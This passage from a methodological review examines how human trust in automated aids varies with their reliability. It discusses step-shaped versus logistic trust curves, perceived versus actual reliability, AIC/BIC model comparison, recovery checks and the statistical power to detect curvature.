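| 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Average trust in the group with clustered switching points follows an S-shape close to a logistic curve with a midpoint of 75% and a steepness of about 15. The average is a straight line in the group whose ten switching points are evenly spaced. Each operator's trust changes in a single step in both groups, so the shape of the average shows only how the switching points are distributed. An average can therefore be S-shaped even if no individual's trust is.

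Dietvorst's studies show that an average can hide differences between individuals. In the flower study, 28% of people reported a single drop in happiness as the error grew, and 69% several. In the die study, 51% reported a single drop and 47% several.

Testing each person at several levels of reliability would show whether individual trust falls in a step, though the levels a person had already experienced could distort the result. If each person experiences only one level, the spread of ratings still provides a clue, because individual steps should split ratings near the middle of the curve into a high group and a low group, with few in between. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the 70% reliable aid averaged 56.6, with a standard deviation of 25.7. If everyone had chosen either 0 or 100, the standard deviation would have been about 50, so at least the most extreme version of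 the step pattern is wrong.

Tan and colleagues dealt with part of the problem in their analysis of failure reports by estimating how thresholds varied between participants.

#### Actual and perceived reliability

Trust presumably depends on how reliable the automation seems, but most graphs plot trust against its actual reliability. Suppose everyone trusts an aid only if at least 15 of its first 20 recommendations are right, which is a sharp threshold at 75% observed reliability. If errors occur at random, some people will see a good aid fall below that threshold, and others will see a bad aid reach it.

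| Actual reliability | People who trust the aid |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 50% | 2% |

Misperceiving reliability can make a step in trust look like a smooth S-curve when trust is plotted against actual reliability. It can also hide a real S-shape. If people think that aids with reliabilities from 50% to 100% are all between 65% and 85% reliable, their trust might never reach the flat parts of the curve.

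Researchers who ask people to estimate the automation's reliability can plot trust against those estimates as well as against actual reliability. Participants in the drone experiment rated the drones' reliability after every trial, so their data could be plotted both ways. However, a participant in a generous mood might rate both reliability and trust highly, which would make the two seem more closely related than they are.

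### Choosing between curves

A logistic curve with four free parameters will nearly always fit the data it was fitted to better than a straight line with two. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2p − 2 ln(M)

BIC = p ln(n) − 2 ln(M)

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and M is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower values are better. With one rating from each of 350 people, the logistic curve's two extra parameters add 4 to its AIC and 11.7 to its BIC. Its sum of squared errors would therefore have to be at least 1.1% smaller than the line's to give it a lower AIC, and at least 3.3% smaller to give it a lower BIC.

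The two criteria can therefore favour different models. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), a study of decision-making, AIC favoured the full model and BIC favoured two simpler versions. The researchers used model recovery to check the comparison, simulating data from each model and testing whether the comparison identified the right one. Data from the full model were often attributed to one of the simpler versions, so a better score for a simpler version was weak evidence against the full model.

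Parameter recovery is a related check that tests a single model by fitting it to ratings simulated from a curve with a known midpoint and steepness. If the estimates are often far from the true values, the experiment cannot measure those parameters, even if the curve fits well.

Researchers can also compare models by testing their predictions on data not used to fit them. The best way to test the shape of a trust curve is to hold out a whole level of reliability. If they hold out only some of the people at each level, even a model with the wrong shape can do well by fitting the average at each level. Suppose trust follows the logistic curve with a midpoint of 75% and a steepness of 20. A straight line fitted to the averages at 60, 70, 90 and 100% reliability would predict a trust of 57 at 80% reliability, but the true value is 73.

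#### Why a good fit is weak support

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued that a good fit alone is weak support for a theory. Readers also need to know which results the theory rules out, how precise the data are, and whether there were plausible results the theory could not have fitted.

A logistic curve rules out very few shapes if its parameters can take any value. It can approximate a step, a line, or even a curve that is steepest near perfect reliability. For example, with a midpoint of 100%, a steepness of 5.5, a floor of 18.5 and a ceiling of 181.5, it stays within 4 points of Guo and Yang's curve for weights of 20 and 50 at every reliability from 50% to 100%. That ceiling is impossible on a 100-point scale, but readers would not see it in a report that gave only the R².

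Researchers can test the S-shape if they commit in advance to a midpoint well below 100% reliability, a ceiling within the trust scale and a minimum steepness. The curve should then bend twice within the range of reliabilities tested, and it should fit clearly better than a straight line or a curve that is steepest near 100% reliability. Gao and Lee fitted their logistic curve to their own simulation, without a test of this kind.

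#### Reliabilities of 70, 80 and 90%

A study that tests aids at 70, 80 and 90% reliability can detect a bend only by comparing the drop in trust from 90% to 80% with the drop from 80% to 70%. The table shows how much larger the second drop is for four logistic curves from 0 to 100. It also gives the approximate chance that this difference would be statistically significant with 25 people at each reliability level and a standard deviation of 20 in the ratings.

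| Logistic curve | Trust at 70% | Trust at 80% | Trust at 90% | Difference between the falls | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint 80%, steepness 20 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 0 | 5% |
| Midpoint 70%, steepness 10 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 13% |
| Midpoint 60%, steepness 20 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 8.6 | 14% |
| Midpoint 70%, steepness 20 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 28.0 | 81% |

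The three points on a logistic curve with its midpoint at 80% lie exactly on a straight line, so no number of participants would distinguish the two. The 5% in the table is the rate of false positives. The curve with a midpoint of 70% and a steepness of 10 would need about 285 people at each level for an 80% chance of detection. Only the steep curve with a midpoint of 70% would probably be detected with 25, and a bent line with its threshold at 80% could produce a similar result.

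Yang and colleagues summarised their single-item ratings as a straight line, but a logistic curve appears to fit them about equally well. A logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 has two free parameters, as the line does. If the three groups were the same size, the best-fitting curve has a midpoint of about 65% and a steepness of about 6, and its AIC is only about 0.6 lower than the line's. Researchers usually treat differences below 2 as negligible. A four-parameter logistic curve could pass through all three averages, but the line would still have the lower AIC, because the curve's better fit would reduce its AIC by about 1 while its two extra parameters would add 4.
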